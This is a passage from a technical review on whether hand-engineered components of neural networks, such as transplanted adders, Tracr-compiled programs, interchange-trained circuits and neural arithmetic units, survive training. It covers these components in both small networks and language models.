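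This is substantial reuse, and it is greater for the kinds of question where the adder is more relevant. But a node that the network still uses may also have taken on other jobs. In mixed networks, a single head often produces the digit needed for addition and the digits for both kinds of subtraction, and later parts of the network select among them. An inserted head that produced all three would be both preserved and repurposed.

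Quirke and colleagues also found this sharing in mixed networks trained from scratch, so it does not depend on the transplant. They found the same basic set of sub-tasks in all 27 of their accurate addition and mixed networks. Finding an adder after training therefore does not show that it is the inserted one. Its location in the heads that received the copied weights is better evidence of inheritance. The counts for subtraction are less certain than those for addition. When the researchers disabled everything outside their map of useful nodes in a six-digit mixed network, addition kept 89% of its accuracy, but subtraction with a positive answer kept only about half.

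In two further runs, the researchers tried to hold the adder in place by copying its original weights back every 100 steps. They report that this lowered accuracy, and conclude that the inserted weights need freedom to adapt. The errors per million questions for six-digit networks were:

| Inserted weights | Runs | Addition errors | Subtraction errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to change | 6 | 0–3 | 0–5 |
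| Useful heads reset | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Useful heads and MLPs reset | 1 | 17 | 3,120 |

Resetting the heads alone made little difference. The large increase came when the researchers also reset the MLPs, which suggests that most of the necessary adaptation happened in the MLPs. However, each figure comes from one run, and the reset networks had one or two extra layers. Periodic resetting is also more disruptive than freezing, because the rest of the network adjusts to the changed weights for 100 steps before they are abruptly reset.

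A transplanted adder can become much less accurate during training, even when the training data still includes addition. One 11-digit network that started with an adder made 11,066 addition errors per million after training, although addition was a fifth of its training data. A network of the same size trained from scratch on addition and the new task made none, and an 11-digit network trained only on addition made 2 per million. Other networks with transplanted adders, including one for 10 digits, remained highly accurate, and this single poor run may reflect bad luck.

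### Adding new parts without disturbing the old ones

A transplanted module can fail before training changes it. If the new heads and neurons around it start with random weights, they add noise to the residual stream, so the module no longer receives the inputs it was trained on.

An experiment with the board game Domineering shows a simple way to avoid this. In Domineering, one player places dominoes vertically and the other horizontally. A researcher trained a small transformer to evaluate positions and choose moves on a 16 × 16 board, then copied it into the first three layers of a larger one. Each new neuron adds to the stream a term of the form

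v · φ(u·x)

where x is the input, u holds the neuron's input weights, φ is the nonlinear function and v holds its output weights. The researcher left u random and set v to zero. The neuron therefore adds nothing, and the stream passes through the copied layers exactly as it did in the small network. For new attention heads, the researcher likewise set the output matrix to zero.

The new parts can still learn. As with the unused edge filter, v receives a gradient even while it is zero, and u can start to change one step later. If both u and v started at zero in a ReLU neuron, neither would receive a gradient, so neither would change.

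The experiment tested whether a known representation would survive training. The small network also learned to predict, for each of sixteen sectors of the board, the number of legal vertical moves minus the number of legal horizontal ones. The larger network never trained on that extra task. After its training, a linear probe at the last copied layer explained about 33% of the variance in the sector values, compared with about 28% in networks of the same size without a transplant. These figures are averages over three random seeds.

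In a second control, the transplanted network had not learned the sector task, and the probe did worse than in networks without any transplant. The gain therefore seems to come from the extra task and not from starting with trained weights in general.

However, a gap of five percentage points is small for a quantity that the small network had explicitly learned to predict, and it was still shrinking when training ended. One curve fitted to the decline eventually reaches zero, while another levels off above it. The researcher guessed that the gap would settle a little above four points but could not rule out zero. A probe also cannot show whether the larger network used the sector values to play. This component was less directly relevant to the new task than the adder was, and it received no further training on its own. Both differences could explain why it left a weaker trace.

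### Hand-written starts and linked programs

In principle, a person could write a network's starting weights by hand for a realistic task and then train them. One very preliminary attempt used a small version of IsarStep, a benchmark in which a model fills in a missing step of a mathematical proof. After training, the hand-constructed network beat a randomly initialised one by 6.1% in top-1 accuracy, which counts only the model's first answer, and by 9.1% in top-10 accuracy. It reached most of the accuracy of a pre-trained network with 18% of the modules.

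That is useful evidence about the value of a good initialization but, as with the DNA rules of the 1990s, little evidence about whether the engineered components survive training. The researcher describes the result as still highly interpretable, but a stronger test would compare the construction before and after training and remove its parts one at a time.

Another approach is to compile a program and connect it to networks that learn. *Cajal* is a programming language for this purpose. *Compiling to linear neurons* (2025) proves that its programs compile to linear neurons, through which gradients can pass. Ordinary program steps such as "if this bit is 1, return x, otherwise return y" are hard to train through because the result jumps from one value to the other. If two numbers p₁ and p₀ represent the bit, a linear version can return

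p₁ · x + p₀ · y

This agrees with the program when the pair is (1, 0) or (0, 1) and changes smoothly in between. A trainable network can supply the bit and learn from the error in the result.

In the experiments, linking compiled neurons to other networks set part of those networks' function before learning began. The combined networks learned faster, needed less data and were easier to debug. *Compiling to recurrent neurons* (2025) extends the language with iteration and reports similar gains over networks programmed without it. Faster learning suggests that the compiled part helped early in training, but not that the network still relied on it at the end.

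The second paper also warns that linking in vectors with a large norm (overall size) can destabilise training, and suggests that a compiler could limit the norm to prevent this. The compiled counters had a related problem, gradient spikes, which the researchers in that study attributed to sparse weights. Limiting the size of compiled values might make such components easier to train, but in a Tracr program it could also shrink the large scores that protect its attention patterns from the gradient.

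## Training losses that hold an algorithm in place

In most of those experiments, nothing tied the component to its original computation once training began. A soft constraint keeps the component close to that computation by penalising departures from it. The penalty can apply to the network's intermediate values or to their effect on its output.

### Copying a program's variables into GPT-2

Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, trained GPT-2-large, an older language model from OpenAI, to follow programs compiled with Tracr. One program adds two numbers, and another counts the x's in a string of x's and y's. The third recognises Shuffle-Dyck, a language of balanced brackets in which pairs of different types may cross, so that "[(])" is valid. For each program, the researchers trained a copy of GPT-2 on the sum of three losses:

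L = L_CE + L_ALG + L_KL

L_CE is the cross-entropy on the answers to the task. L_KL penalises changes to GPT-2's original predictions on ordinary web text, so that the model keeps its general abilities. L_ALG ties the model to the program. A trainable linear map M converts GPT-2's residual stream after layer i, written h_i, into a vector as long as the compiled network's stream c_i. L_ALG is then the average over the compiled network's layers of

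1 − cos(M h_i, c_i)

which is zero when the two vectors point the same way.

A low L_ALG does not show that GPT-2 uses the program's variables. M acts as a linear probe trained alongside the model, with a step size a hundred times larger, and GPT-2 could get its answers from directions that M does not read. The average match can also stay high when a value is wrong. The Shuffle-Dyck program has about thirty variables, and if each is stored as a single 1, one wrong value lowers the cosine only from 1 to about 0.97.

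To make the model rely on the variables, Vergara-Browne and Soto added a swap during training. At the last layer with a compiled counterpart, they split the stream into the part p that M reads and the remainder r, and then took r from a different example in the batch:

h′ = p(this example) + r(another example)

Later layers could therefore learn about the current input only from p.

On new examples of the kind used in training, the model scored 99.9% on Shuffle-Dyck, 99.2% on counting and 95.0% on addition. A model fine-tuned with L_CE and L_KL but without L_ALG or the swap scored 100%, 99.8% and 99.7%. The extra constraints therefore reduced accuracy only slightly except on addition, and predictions on unrelated text barely changed. The constraints also made the residual stream readable. For example, as the model reads "[(])", the number of open round brackets decoded from the stream runs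 0, 1, 1, 0, as the program requires.

The researchers then added noise to the stream of the Shuffle-Dyck model. At every strength they tried, noise in the directions that encode the program's final variables did more damage than noise in the same number of random directions, so the model depends on those directions. The swap had scrambled everything else, which already made this likely. Noise in the final variables also can't show whether the model computed its answer from the bracket counts, as the program does, or computed it some other way and stored the counts as well.

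### Beyond the training data

If GPT-2 had acquired the whole algorithm, it should have solved unfamiliar inputs that the compiled program can solve. Some of the tests were of this kind, while others went beyond what the program was compiled for:

| Test | Within the program's range? | Tracr-Injection | Plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle-Dyck, last bracket removed | yes | 96.6% | 75.3% |
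| Shuffle-Dyck, up to triple length | no | 98.5% | 88.6% |
| Shuffle-Dyck, a fourth type of bracket | no | 99.1% | 84.3% |
| Addition with long carries, such as 299 + 1 | yes | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Addition of four-digit numbers | no | 0.9% | 6.6% |
| Counting, strings of x's only | yes | 21.9% | 33.3% |
| Counting, every y replaced by z | yes | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| Counting, up to triple length | no | 2.8% | 3.5% |

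The z test is the clearest evidence that the counting algorithm did not transfer. The program counts x's and ignores every other letter, so replacing y with z should change nothing, yet accuracy fell from 99.2% to 4.6%. The poor scores on four-digit sums and long counting strings are weaker evidence, because the compiled program would have failed on those inputs too.

Only Shuffle-Dyck improved clearly. In one test, every string is missing its last bracket and is therefore unbalanced, so a model that leaned towards answering "no" would have an advantage. The other gains came on inputs outside the program's range, so an exact copy of the program can't explain them. The injected bracket counts may have led GPT-2 to a more general solution of its own. Each figure comes from a single random seed, and Vergara-Browne and Soto acknowledge that the model probably stops representing the program's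 variables on inputs very unlike its training data.

The counting data contained no z, so no example taught GPT-2 to treat a z as "not an x". The parity networks that Shaw and colleagues trained on a program's intermediate values also learned only what their training data covered. The choice of program can help: Shaw and colleagues' addition program needs the same rules for three-digit numbers as for longer ones, so short sums are in principle enough to determine a procedure that works at any length.

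*A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) describes compiling exact circuits directly into a pretrained model's weights, without gradient training. Anyone who later trained such a model would again be starting from hand-set components.

### Training cause and effect

L_ALG supervises values but not the links between them. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) proposed *interchange intervention training*, which supervises those links. The designer pairs each variable in the program with a group of neurons. Training then replaces a value computed for one input with the corresponding value computed for another, in both the program and the network, and penalises the network if its answer differs from the program's.

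Their smallest example is a network that computes "x₁ and x₂", with inputs of 0 or 1. Its two hidden values are

a = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and c = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

and it answers "true" if a + c exceeds 1. The designer wants a to represent the first input and c the second. One interchange goes as follows:

1. Run the network on the source input (1, 0) and record a = 0.45.
2. Run it on the base input (0, 1), where c = 0.5, and overwrite a with the recorded 0.45.
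3. The sum is 0.95, so the network answers "false".
4. Make the same swap in the program. Its first variable is now 1 and its second is 1, so the right answer is "true".
5. Use "true" as the label and take a gradient step.

Before this step, the network was right on all four ordinary inputs but on only 81.25% of the possible interchanges. It relied on the small cross-terms, the traces of the "wrong" input. On the input (1, 1), the two main weights contributed only 0.95, and the cross-terms supplied the last 0.1. A single update raised the main weights and the bias enough to get every interchange right.

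Geiger and colleagues also tested the method on larger networks. In one task, an image contains four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The training images never showed certain digits in certain corners, such as a 2 in the top right, but the test images did. *Interchange accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network and the program agree:

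| Training method | Accuracy, training images | Accuracy, test images | Interchange accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Ordinary, plus predicting each digit from its neurons | 99.6% | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Interchange within the same corner | 99.4% | 0.1% | 16.9% |
| Interchange within and between corners | 99.6% | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Ordinary, with corners of the images swapped | 99.4% | 90.9% | 92.0% |

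Supervising the intermediate values did not help on the test images. Interchanges within the same corner did not help either, although the network followed the program on 99.5% of interchanges between training images. The improvement came from moving a digit's representation from one corner to another, which gave later layers combinations missing from the data. Swapping parts of the images themselves worked almost as well. So training the causal links made the network follow the program on training images, but generalisation depended on which swaps the training included.

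The difference between correct answers and correct structure is clearer in a language task. The researchers trained BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. After training on extra examples made by recombining phrases, BERT answered almost perfectly but had very low interchange accuracy. Interchange training brought both accuracies close to 100% when the researchers applied it to the sixth layer or later.

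### Closing off other routes

Interchange training swaps values only at neurons that the designer has paired with a variable, and the other neurons can still influence the output. For example, one unpaired neuron could add x and another could subtract it. The two cancel out on every ordinary input, and swaps at the paired neurons don't affect them, but changing either one changes the answer.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) added a *strictness loss*. At each training step, they replaced the activations of an attention head or MLP not paired with any part of the program with those from another input, and penalised the network if its answer was no longer correct. They used this loss to train 86 small transformers to implement known algorithms, 85 of which came from Tracr programs. They trained the main models until every validation interchange matched the program and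 no swap in an unpaired part changed an answer. Comparison networks trained without the strictness loss also matched the program on the validation interchanges, but their unpaired parts often affected the output.

These checks are the strongest in this group of studies because they test whether the network uses the intended parts and no others. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with their averages, only the paired parts mattered, but when they used zeros, some unpaired parts mattered too. They say that the intended circuit may not fully explain the network's behavior, though they add that many people consider zeroing unreliable. The strictness loss lets an unpaired part contribute a constant, which zeroing removes, and nothing keeps that contribution constant on inputs outside the task. Each network also performs only one small task, so the imposed algorithm never had to share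 the network's capacity with other skills.

A similar problem arises when language models learn to report on their own internal states, such as the activation of a neuron. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that when training supervised only the reports, they bypassed the relevant internal state. Adding a loss based on interventions fixed most of the problem without making the ordinary reports worse.

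### Structure that the data can override

Sometimes a designer is confident of a general property but not of an exact algorithm. For the edge filter, one such property is that shifting the image shifts the edge map by the same amount. A layer is *equivariant* to a transformation if transforming its input transforms its output in the same way. Convolutional layers, which slide filters over an image, are equivariant to shifts by construction, so training cannot remove the property.

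Finzi, Benton and Wilson (2021), in *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints*, turned this hard constraint into a preference. They put an unrestricted layer B beside each structured layer A, so that the output is A(x) + B(x), and penalise the weights by

‖A‖²/2σ_a² + ‖B‖²/2σ_b²

In their tests on simulated physical systems, σ_a² was 100,000 and σ_b² was 1. The penalty on a weight in B is therefore 100,000 times the penalty on a weight of the same size in A, so training should use B only where breaking the symmetry lowers the task loss by more than it raises the penalty.

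When the symmetry was exact, the mixed networks did about as well as rigid networks, which could not break it. When the symmetry was only approximate, as when wind pushes a pendulum, they did better than both rigid and unrestricted networks. They still matched unrestricted networks when the researchers deliberately built in the wrong symmetry. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the mixed network had an error rate of 12.6%, compared with 12.0% for a convolutional network and 37.6% for an unrestricted one.

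Finzi and colleagues also tracked how far the networks departed from the symmetry during training. The departure settled at a much higher level on data with an approximate symmetry than on data with an exact one, so training kept the structure where it fitted the data and partly gave it up elsewhere. This suits a designer who is unsure of the symmetry, but not one who needs the network to be exactly symmetric. In *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026), an unrestricted network given extra training examples matched the task performance of a rigidly symmetric one, but never became exactly symmetric.

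### When the extra loss stops

The results for Tracr-Injection, interchange training and InterpBench all come from networks trained with the extra loss still in place. None of the three reports what happens when training continues without it, and apparently nobody has tested this since.

The closest experiment concerns a network's architecture. In *Training the Untrainable*, Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues (2024) trained networks to match the activations of a fixed "guide" network, layer by layer. A deep network without convolutions normally overfits immediately when trained on photographs, but it did not when a convolutional network guided it. The overfitting did not return even when the researchers disconnected the guide after only 150 steps.

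A brief alignment loss can therefore have a lasting effect. But Subramaniam and colleagues judged this by the training and validation losses, which don't show whether the internal match persisted. A guide with random weights raised accuracy more than a trained guide did, so the guide did not need to contain an algorithm. Using a recurrent network that computed parity perfectly as the guide raised a transformer's accuracy only from 72.0% to 78.5%, and they report no test of removing that guide.

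Existing scores suggest that, in Tracr-Injection, the addition model is more likely to drift than the Shuffle-Dyck model. The Shuffle-Dyck model already solves its task almost perfectly, so the task loss would probably produce only weak gradients after L_ALG was removed. The addition model still gets 5% of familiar sums wrong. Once the swap stopped, training could correct these errors using directions outside the injected subspace, and the program's variables might then lose their influence. The InterpBench models may be more stable because their gradients were very small, as Gupta and colleagues noticed. Small gradients would offer some protection during further training on the same task, but a new task would produce new gradients.

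## Arithmetic modules inside networks and language models

In Tracr-Injection, GPT-2 reproduced addition less accurately than any other algorithm tested, and it had to compute it with its ordinary layers. Other researchers have given networks a separate part designed for arithmetic. Some fix only the part's form and let training find the operation, while others attach a finished calculator that training cannot change. Designers can also fix only how numbers are encoded and leave the arithmetic to the network.

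### Units shaped for arithmetic

A standard network that learns to add from examples usually fails on numbers outside the range it trained on. Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, proposed a layer, the NALU, that can represent exact arithmetic. It builds its weights from two trainable matrices, Ŵ and M̂:

W = tanh(Ŵ) ⊙ σ(M̂)

Here ⊙ multiplies matching entries, tanh ranges from −1 to 1, and σ is the sigmoid, which ranges from 0 to 1. When both functions saturate, every weight in W is close to −1, 0 or 1. The layer then computes

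a = Wx
m = exp(W log(|x| + ε))
g = σ(Gx)
y = g ⊙ a + (1 − g) ⊙ m

The vector a holds sums and differences of the inputs. If the inputs are 312, 89 and 7, the weights 1, 1 and 0 give exactly 401, and changing the second weight to −1 gives 223. The same weights work for numbers of any size. With weights of 0.99 instead of 1, the sum would be 396.99, and the error would grow with the size of the inputs.

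The vector m uses logarithms to turn addition into multiplication and subtraction into division. The small constant ε keeps the logarithm finite when an input is zero. Errors in the weights cause larger errors in the result here. With weights of 0.99, the computed value of 312 × 89 is about 10% too small. The gate g, which has its own trainable weights G, sets how much of a and m goes into the output.

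Since tanh and the sigmoid never reach 1, exact arithmetic requires saturating them, as it did in the LSTM's forget gate. A weight of 0.99999 needs entries of about 6.5 in Ŵ and 12 in M̂. If weight decay halved both, the weight would fall to 0.9945, and the module would compute 312 + 89 as about 399 instead of 401.

In the original tests, the NALU's error on larger numbers rounded to zero for addition, subtraction and multiplication, on a scale where an untrained network scores 100. A standard network scored 42.6 for addition. *Measuring Arithmetic Extrapolation Performance* (Madsen and Johansen, 2019) examined how often training finds the right weights, which these scores do not show. Each network received 100 numbers between 1 and 2 and had to sum two overlapping subsets, then add, subtract, multiply or divide the two sums. A run succeeded only if its error on numbers between 2 and 6 was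 smaller than that of a nearly perfect network whose weights in the summing step were off by 0.00001.

The NALU succeeded in 14 of 100 runs on addition and in none on multiplication or division. Madsen and Johansen say their results do not differ from the original ones but show how much success depends on the random starting weights.

In a second paper, *Neural Arithmetic Units*, Madsen and Johansen (2020) trace part of the problem to the formula for W. The gradient on M̂ contains tanh(Ŵ) as a factor. At the start of training this factor is positive as often as negative, so the expected gradient is zero. Their Neural Addition Unit, or NAU, uses plain weights, clamps them between −1 and 1, and adds a penalty proportional to

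min(|W|, 1 − |W|)

which is zero only at −1, 0 and 1. For multiplication they propose the Neural Multiplication Unit, or NMU, which computes

z = Π (Wᵢxᵢ + 1 − Wᵢ)

with weights between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 includes xᵢ in the product, and a weight of 0 replaces it with 1. This unit handles negative numbers but cannot divide.

The success rates over 100 runs were:

| Unit | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication |
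|---|---|---|---|
| NALU | 14% | 14% | 0% |
| Additive half of the NALU alone | 100% | 100% | not applicable |
| Additive half followed by multiplicative half | not applicable | not applicable | 31% |
| Plain linear layers | 100% | 7% | not applicable |
| NAU, or NAU followed by NMU | 100% | 100% | 98% |

The additive half of the NALU always succeeded by itself, but the full NALU failed at addition 86% of the time. Most of those failures must therefore come from combining the additive half with the multiplicative half and the gate.

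Successful runs did not always find the intended weights. When the additive half learned addition, its worst weight was on average 0.23 away from the nearest intended value (−1, 0 or 1). The total can still be right, because an input that should count once can reach the output through two hidden units, with weights of 0.77 and 0.23 that add up to 1. Reading such weights as a list of operations would be misleading, even though the function is correct.

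Mistry, Farrahi and Hare (2021), in *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules*, tried an easier test with two inputs and one operation. They used nine ranges of training numbers, with 25 random starts for each. The NAU learned addition and subtraction on every range, but no unit learned division on all nine, and the NALU did not learn it on any. Later designs have not removed the difficulty. *Neural Power Units* (2020), for example, uses complex numbers to avoid the NALU's trouble with negative inputs, but its units also failed on some division ranges.

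Irrelevant inputs made even addition harder. With eight of them, the NAU began to fail when the training numbers lay between 1.1 and 1.2, or between −1.2 and −1.1, probably because numbers in such a narrow range are nearly interchangeable. If training moves half a unit of weight from a relevant input to an irrelevant one, the sum changes by at most 0.05 on numbers from 1.1 to 1.2, but by as much as 2.4 on the test numbers, which go up to 6.

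### Gates and detours

A designer could set the weights to −1, 0 and 1 by hand instead of searching for them, but the network would still have to learn when to use the unit. Madsen and Johansen found that the gate's choice between the additive and multiplicative halves was close to random. Both halves converged early in training, and then the gate settled on one, apparently regardless of which was right. Once the gate has settled on the wrong half, almost no gradient reaches the right one. Replacing the two halves with the more reliable NAU and NMU did not improve the gate's choice.

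The NALU's gate also has a structural fault, which Mistry and colleagues illustrate with a simple case. Suppose the task is addition and the inputs include both (2, 2) and (−2, −2). Because the gate is a sigmoid of Gx with no bias,

g(−x) = 1 − g(x)

A NALU gate that selects addition for (2, 2) must select multiplication for (−2, −2). The iNALU, an improved version of the NALU, avoids this by making the gate independent of the input.

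Even when the network uses the unit, it may not use it as intended. In one of their experiments, Madsen and Johansen placed the NMU behind an image network and trained both to multiply handwritten digits. Some networks learned a weight of 0.1 where it should have been 1. For a 9, the image network then supplied 81, because

0.1 × 81 + 1 − 0.1 = 9

The same trick works for every digit d if the image network outputs 10d − 9. The answers are right, but the number entering the multiplier is no longer the digit in the image. Madsen and Johansen added another penalty to prevent this. A frozen multiplier with its weight fixed at 1 would have ruled out this trick, though the layers before it could still have learned some other encoding of the digits.

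A similar doubt applies to one of the NALU's most impressive results. Trask and colleagues trained networks to turn phrases such as "seven hundred and two" into numbers, using only 169 examples. On new phrases, an LSTM alone was off by an average of 29.4, and an LSTM followed by a NALU by 0.41. The NALU clearly improved the network, but training may have repurposed it. Mistry and colleagues question whether it was doing arithmetic here, because it received the LSTM's hidden state rather than numbers and may have had to decode the numbers as well.

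### Compiled networks that override the model

An exact module with fixed weights does not have to learn its operation. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Symbolic Operations*, attached such modules to language models in a system called Neural Comprehension. They used Tracr to compile networks for addition, subtraction and other rule-based tasks. The language model writes its reasoning as usual. When it reaches an operation that a compiled network covers, that network reads the operands from the text and supplies the answer.

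To choose each token, the system joins two lists of scores and takes the highest entry:

(H_L, β · H_C)

The language model produces H_L, whose scores all lie strictly between 0 and 1, and the compiled network produces H_C, which contains a single 1 among zeros. The switch β is either 0 or 1, and when it is 1, the compiled network's choice overrides the language model's, whatever the scores in H_L. In the researchers' example, if the language model answers 148843 to 364425 − 216582, the compiled network corrects this to 147843.

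The language model therefore cannot learn to prefer its own answer. Training could still change which calculations it writes down, but not how the system weighs the two results once a rule applies. So Neural Comprehension is a good test of whether exact arithmetic helps a language model, but it provides little evidence about whether a model would learn to rely on that arithmetic during training.

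On bare sums and differences of up to 40 digits, the system was almost perfectly accurate. A language model fine-tuned on problems of 10 to 20 digits did well only in that range, with errors on shorter problems as well as longer ones. Word problems with large numbers gave a more realistic test. Averaged over three language models, the percentages solved were:

| Problems needing | Model's own written steps | External program | Neural Comprehension |
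|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 18.8% | 20.8% | 21.2% |
| Subtraction | 12.0% | 14.1% | 15.6% |
| Both | 9.3% | 14.8% | 22.2% |

The compiled arithmetic was exact, but most answers were still wrong, presumably because the language models often wrote down the wrong calculation. The largest Llama model tested, with 70 billion weights, scored 43.8% on the addition problems with or without the compiled networks.

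The apparently larger gain on problems needing both operations probably rests on very few examples. Every individual score in that group is a multiple of one eighteenth, which suggests a set of 18 problems. If so, the lead over the external program is four correct answers across all three models.

Weng and colleagues also found that attaching relevant compiled networks improved performance, while attaching irrelevant ones rarely reduced it. This shows that the output depends on the right module, as expected from the switching rule.

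They also automated the construction of new modules. A language model writes 20 candidate programs, and the toolkit compiles them and keeps those that answer a few given examples correctly. A program could pass those examples and still contain the wrong rule, which the compiled module would then follow exactly.

*Algorithmic Language Models with Neurally Compiled Libraries* (2024) argues that a calculator which writes its answer straight into the text can handle only very simple problems. The paper instead attaches compiled programs to a language model and trains the model end to end. It builds on adaptive neural compilation, which turns code into network parameters that training can still change. This approach bears more directly on whether hand-engineered components survive training, because the model has to learn how to use the programs, but it lacks the guarantee that a hard switch provides.

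### Following 312 + 89 through a gated calculator

Dietz and Klakow (2025), in *IGC*, describe a module that leaves more to training. Their Integrated Gated Calculator sits after an early layer of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's weights are all frozen, and the calculator is a fixed sequence of operations that runs on the GPU. Only the layers that feed the calculator and read from it are trainable. They contain 17 million weights, compared with Llama's 8 billion.

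For a request such as "Calculate 312 + 89", the module works as follows:

1. It waits until the user's message ends, so that the whole calculation is available.
2. An attention mechanism finds the tokens that matter and produces, for each digit position, a probability for every possible digit. It also produces probabilities for the operation. Ideally, the most likely digits are 3, 1 and 2 for one number and 8 and 9 for the other, and the most likely operation is addition.
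3. The calculator takes the most likely digit in each position and the most likely operation, and computes 401.
4. A second set of trainable layers converts 401 into changes to Llama's activations at the tokens that follow. A separate gate for each token controls the size of the change.
5. Llama's remaining layers process the altered activations, and the model writes "401".

The module stores its result and reuses it for the following tokens, so the calculation runs only once. If step 2 reads 89 as 39, the calculator returns 351.

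The input and output sides need different training methods. Picking the most likely digit is a discrete choice with no useful gradient, so the language model's loss cannot train the layers in step 2 through the calculator. Dietz and Klakow therefore label each training example with the correct operands and operation, and train those layers directly on the labels. The gates and the rest of step 4 learn from the language model's ordinary loss. During training, Dietz and Klakow also replace the calculator's result with the correct one, so that the output side can start learning before the input side is reliable.

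The output gates therefore receive a useful signal from the first training step, which should reduce gradient starvation. Because the operands have labels, the network cannot learn an arbitrary encoding for them, like the one in which 81 stood for 9.

On BigBench Arithmetic, which covers the four basic operations on numbers of up to five digits, the system reached 98 to 99% accuracy. It outperformed Google's much larger language model PaLM, but Dietz and Klakow note that the comparison is slightly unfair because their model was fine-tuned, while PaLM was only given a few examples in its prompt. Their fairer baseline, Llama with an added trainable module of the same size, trained on the same data but without a calculator, did much worse. The calculator is exact, so the system's remaining errors must come from the trained layers or from Llama itself.

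The gates can also learn to stay near zero when a task needs no arithmetic. Dietz and Klakow found no interference with the other tasks they tested, though those tasks were easy to recognise from their wording.

*Sketchpad* (2026) is about certified exact arithmetic with a small vision-language model. It cites OccamLLM, a 2024 system also designed for exact arithmetic in a single step.

### Encoding numbers by hand

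Llama 3.1 splits numbers into chunks of up to three digits, starting from the left. In 312, the token "312" stands for three hundred and twelve, but in 3125 the same token stands for 3,120, so the model has to infer its value from the surrounding tokens. Dietz and Klakow had serious trouble with this when they aligned the calculator's digits on the right, as people do on paper, but aligning them on the left solved the problem.

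A hand-made encoding can remove the ambiguity by giving every number a single token whose vector follows a formula. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) argues for this on grounds of efficiency. In its tests, language models that did little or no reasoning before answering were excellent at addition but very poor at multiplication and division. Models that reasoned at length did better, but used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens on a single calculation.

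A Fourier encoding is one such formula. It represents a number n by points on several circles, each with its own period T:

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

On a circle with period 10, numbers with the same last digit share a point. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles:

| Period | Angle of 312 | Angle of 89 | Sum of angles | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72° | 324° | 36° | last digit 1 |
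| 100 | 43.2° | 320.4° | 3.6° | last two digits 01 |
| 1,000 | 112.32° | 32.04° | 144.36° | 401 |

Only the largest circle contains the whole answer, but neighbouring numbers on it are 0.36° apart, so an error of more than 0.18° gives the wrong number. On the smallest circle, the error has to exceed 18°. A network that uses several circles can therefore get the last digits right even when its calculation is rough.

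The encoding supplies the angles but does not add them. For that, the network needs something equivalent to

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

which involves multiplying activations from two different numbers. Ordinary MLP layers can only approximate such products. A frozen Fourier encoding is therefore an exact input feature, and whether the model adds correctly still depends on what training does in the later layers.

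### How language models add without help

A hand-made encoding of this kind may duplicate what training already produces. According to *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), language models learn to use trigonometry for addition without anyone building it in.

Other studies describe less systematic methods. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, argue that language models learn the simplest shortcuts that fit their training data, each mapping a few input digits to a single output digit. In 312 + 89, for example, the 2 and the 9 are enough to determine the final 1. The tens digit is harder because it also depends on the carry from the units. A model that missed that carry would add the 1 and the 8 to get 9, and answer 391 instead of 401.

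Errors of this kind seem to be typical. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) treats most of language models' addition mistakes as wrong carries, because the models usually add the digits in each column correctly. The wrong answer in Weng and colleagues' subtraction example fits this pattern. It is 148843 instead of 147843, and a missed borrow would explain the difference in the thousands digit.

In *Arithmetic with Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2023) found support for a more general method in a small model trained on binary addition and multiplication. They suggest that the model converts the symbols into internal values, calculates with those, and converts the result back. The studies concern different models and tasks, so the method may vary between them.

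Whatever method a language model uses for arithmetic, it can be well established before anyone attaches a module. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found that Llama models use the same arithmetic circuit for symbolic sums, computer code and word problems. Experiments that disabled this circuit, or kept only this circuit, showed that it was both necessary and sufficient for the arithmetic. If an added calculator module responded only to requests in one format, the model would still use this circuit for the others.

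A module can also get its operands from the model's own representations. *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs using Neurosymbolic Representations* (2025) trains a linear encoder to read both numbers and the operation from a hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B at the most recent token. For the gated calculator, by contrast, a version that read from fixed positions performed much worse than one that searched the text with attention.

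### Competition with the model's own arithmetic

None of the systems above leaves a language model entirely free to choose between its own method of arithmetic and an exact one. Neural Comprehension uses a rule to make the choice, and the gated calculator keeps Llama frozen and labels the operands.

The closest thing to a free choice is an extra experiment by Dietz and Klakow. They added a trainable shortcut around the calculator, so that information about the problem could pass directly from the input side to the output side. They compared three versions:

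- With the calculator alone, the network converged within 70 epochs and stayed accurate on the test problems.
- With the shortcut alone, it learned the answer format and then stopped improving.
- With both, its test accuracy varied a great deal and ended up lower than with the calculator alone.

So an inferior alternative made the exact module less effective, even though the module was still present and had correct labels. Dietz and Klakow suggest that the network learned the shortcut faster, but that the shortcut generalised poorly and that it and the module interfered with each other. Gradient starvation would produce this result, but so would interference alone, in which the output layers mix a correct result with an incorrect one. Ablating the calculator in a network trained with both routes would help distinguish between these explanations.

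Training reused most of the transplanted adder, but the adder had less competition because the rest of its network started without any arithmetic of its own. A pretrained language model is a harder case. The evidence so far suggests that it will use an exact module when the designer blocks other ways of computing the answer or supervises the connection to the module, and that the result is less reliable when another way remains available.

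### Calling a calculator instead

An external calculator seems much simpler than these approaches, because nobody needs to train gates or compile weights. Dietz and Klakow accept that a model with a calculator can solve arithmetic problems of any complexity perfectly, but they object that moving data between the graphics processor and the main processor takes time. They also object that models usually learn to use tools only after pretraining, so they cannot learn during pretraining to use arithmetic as a step in a larger task.

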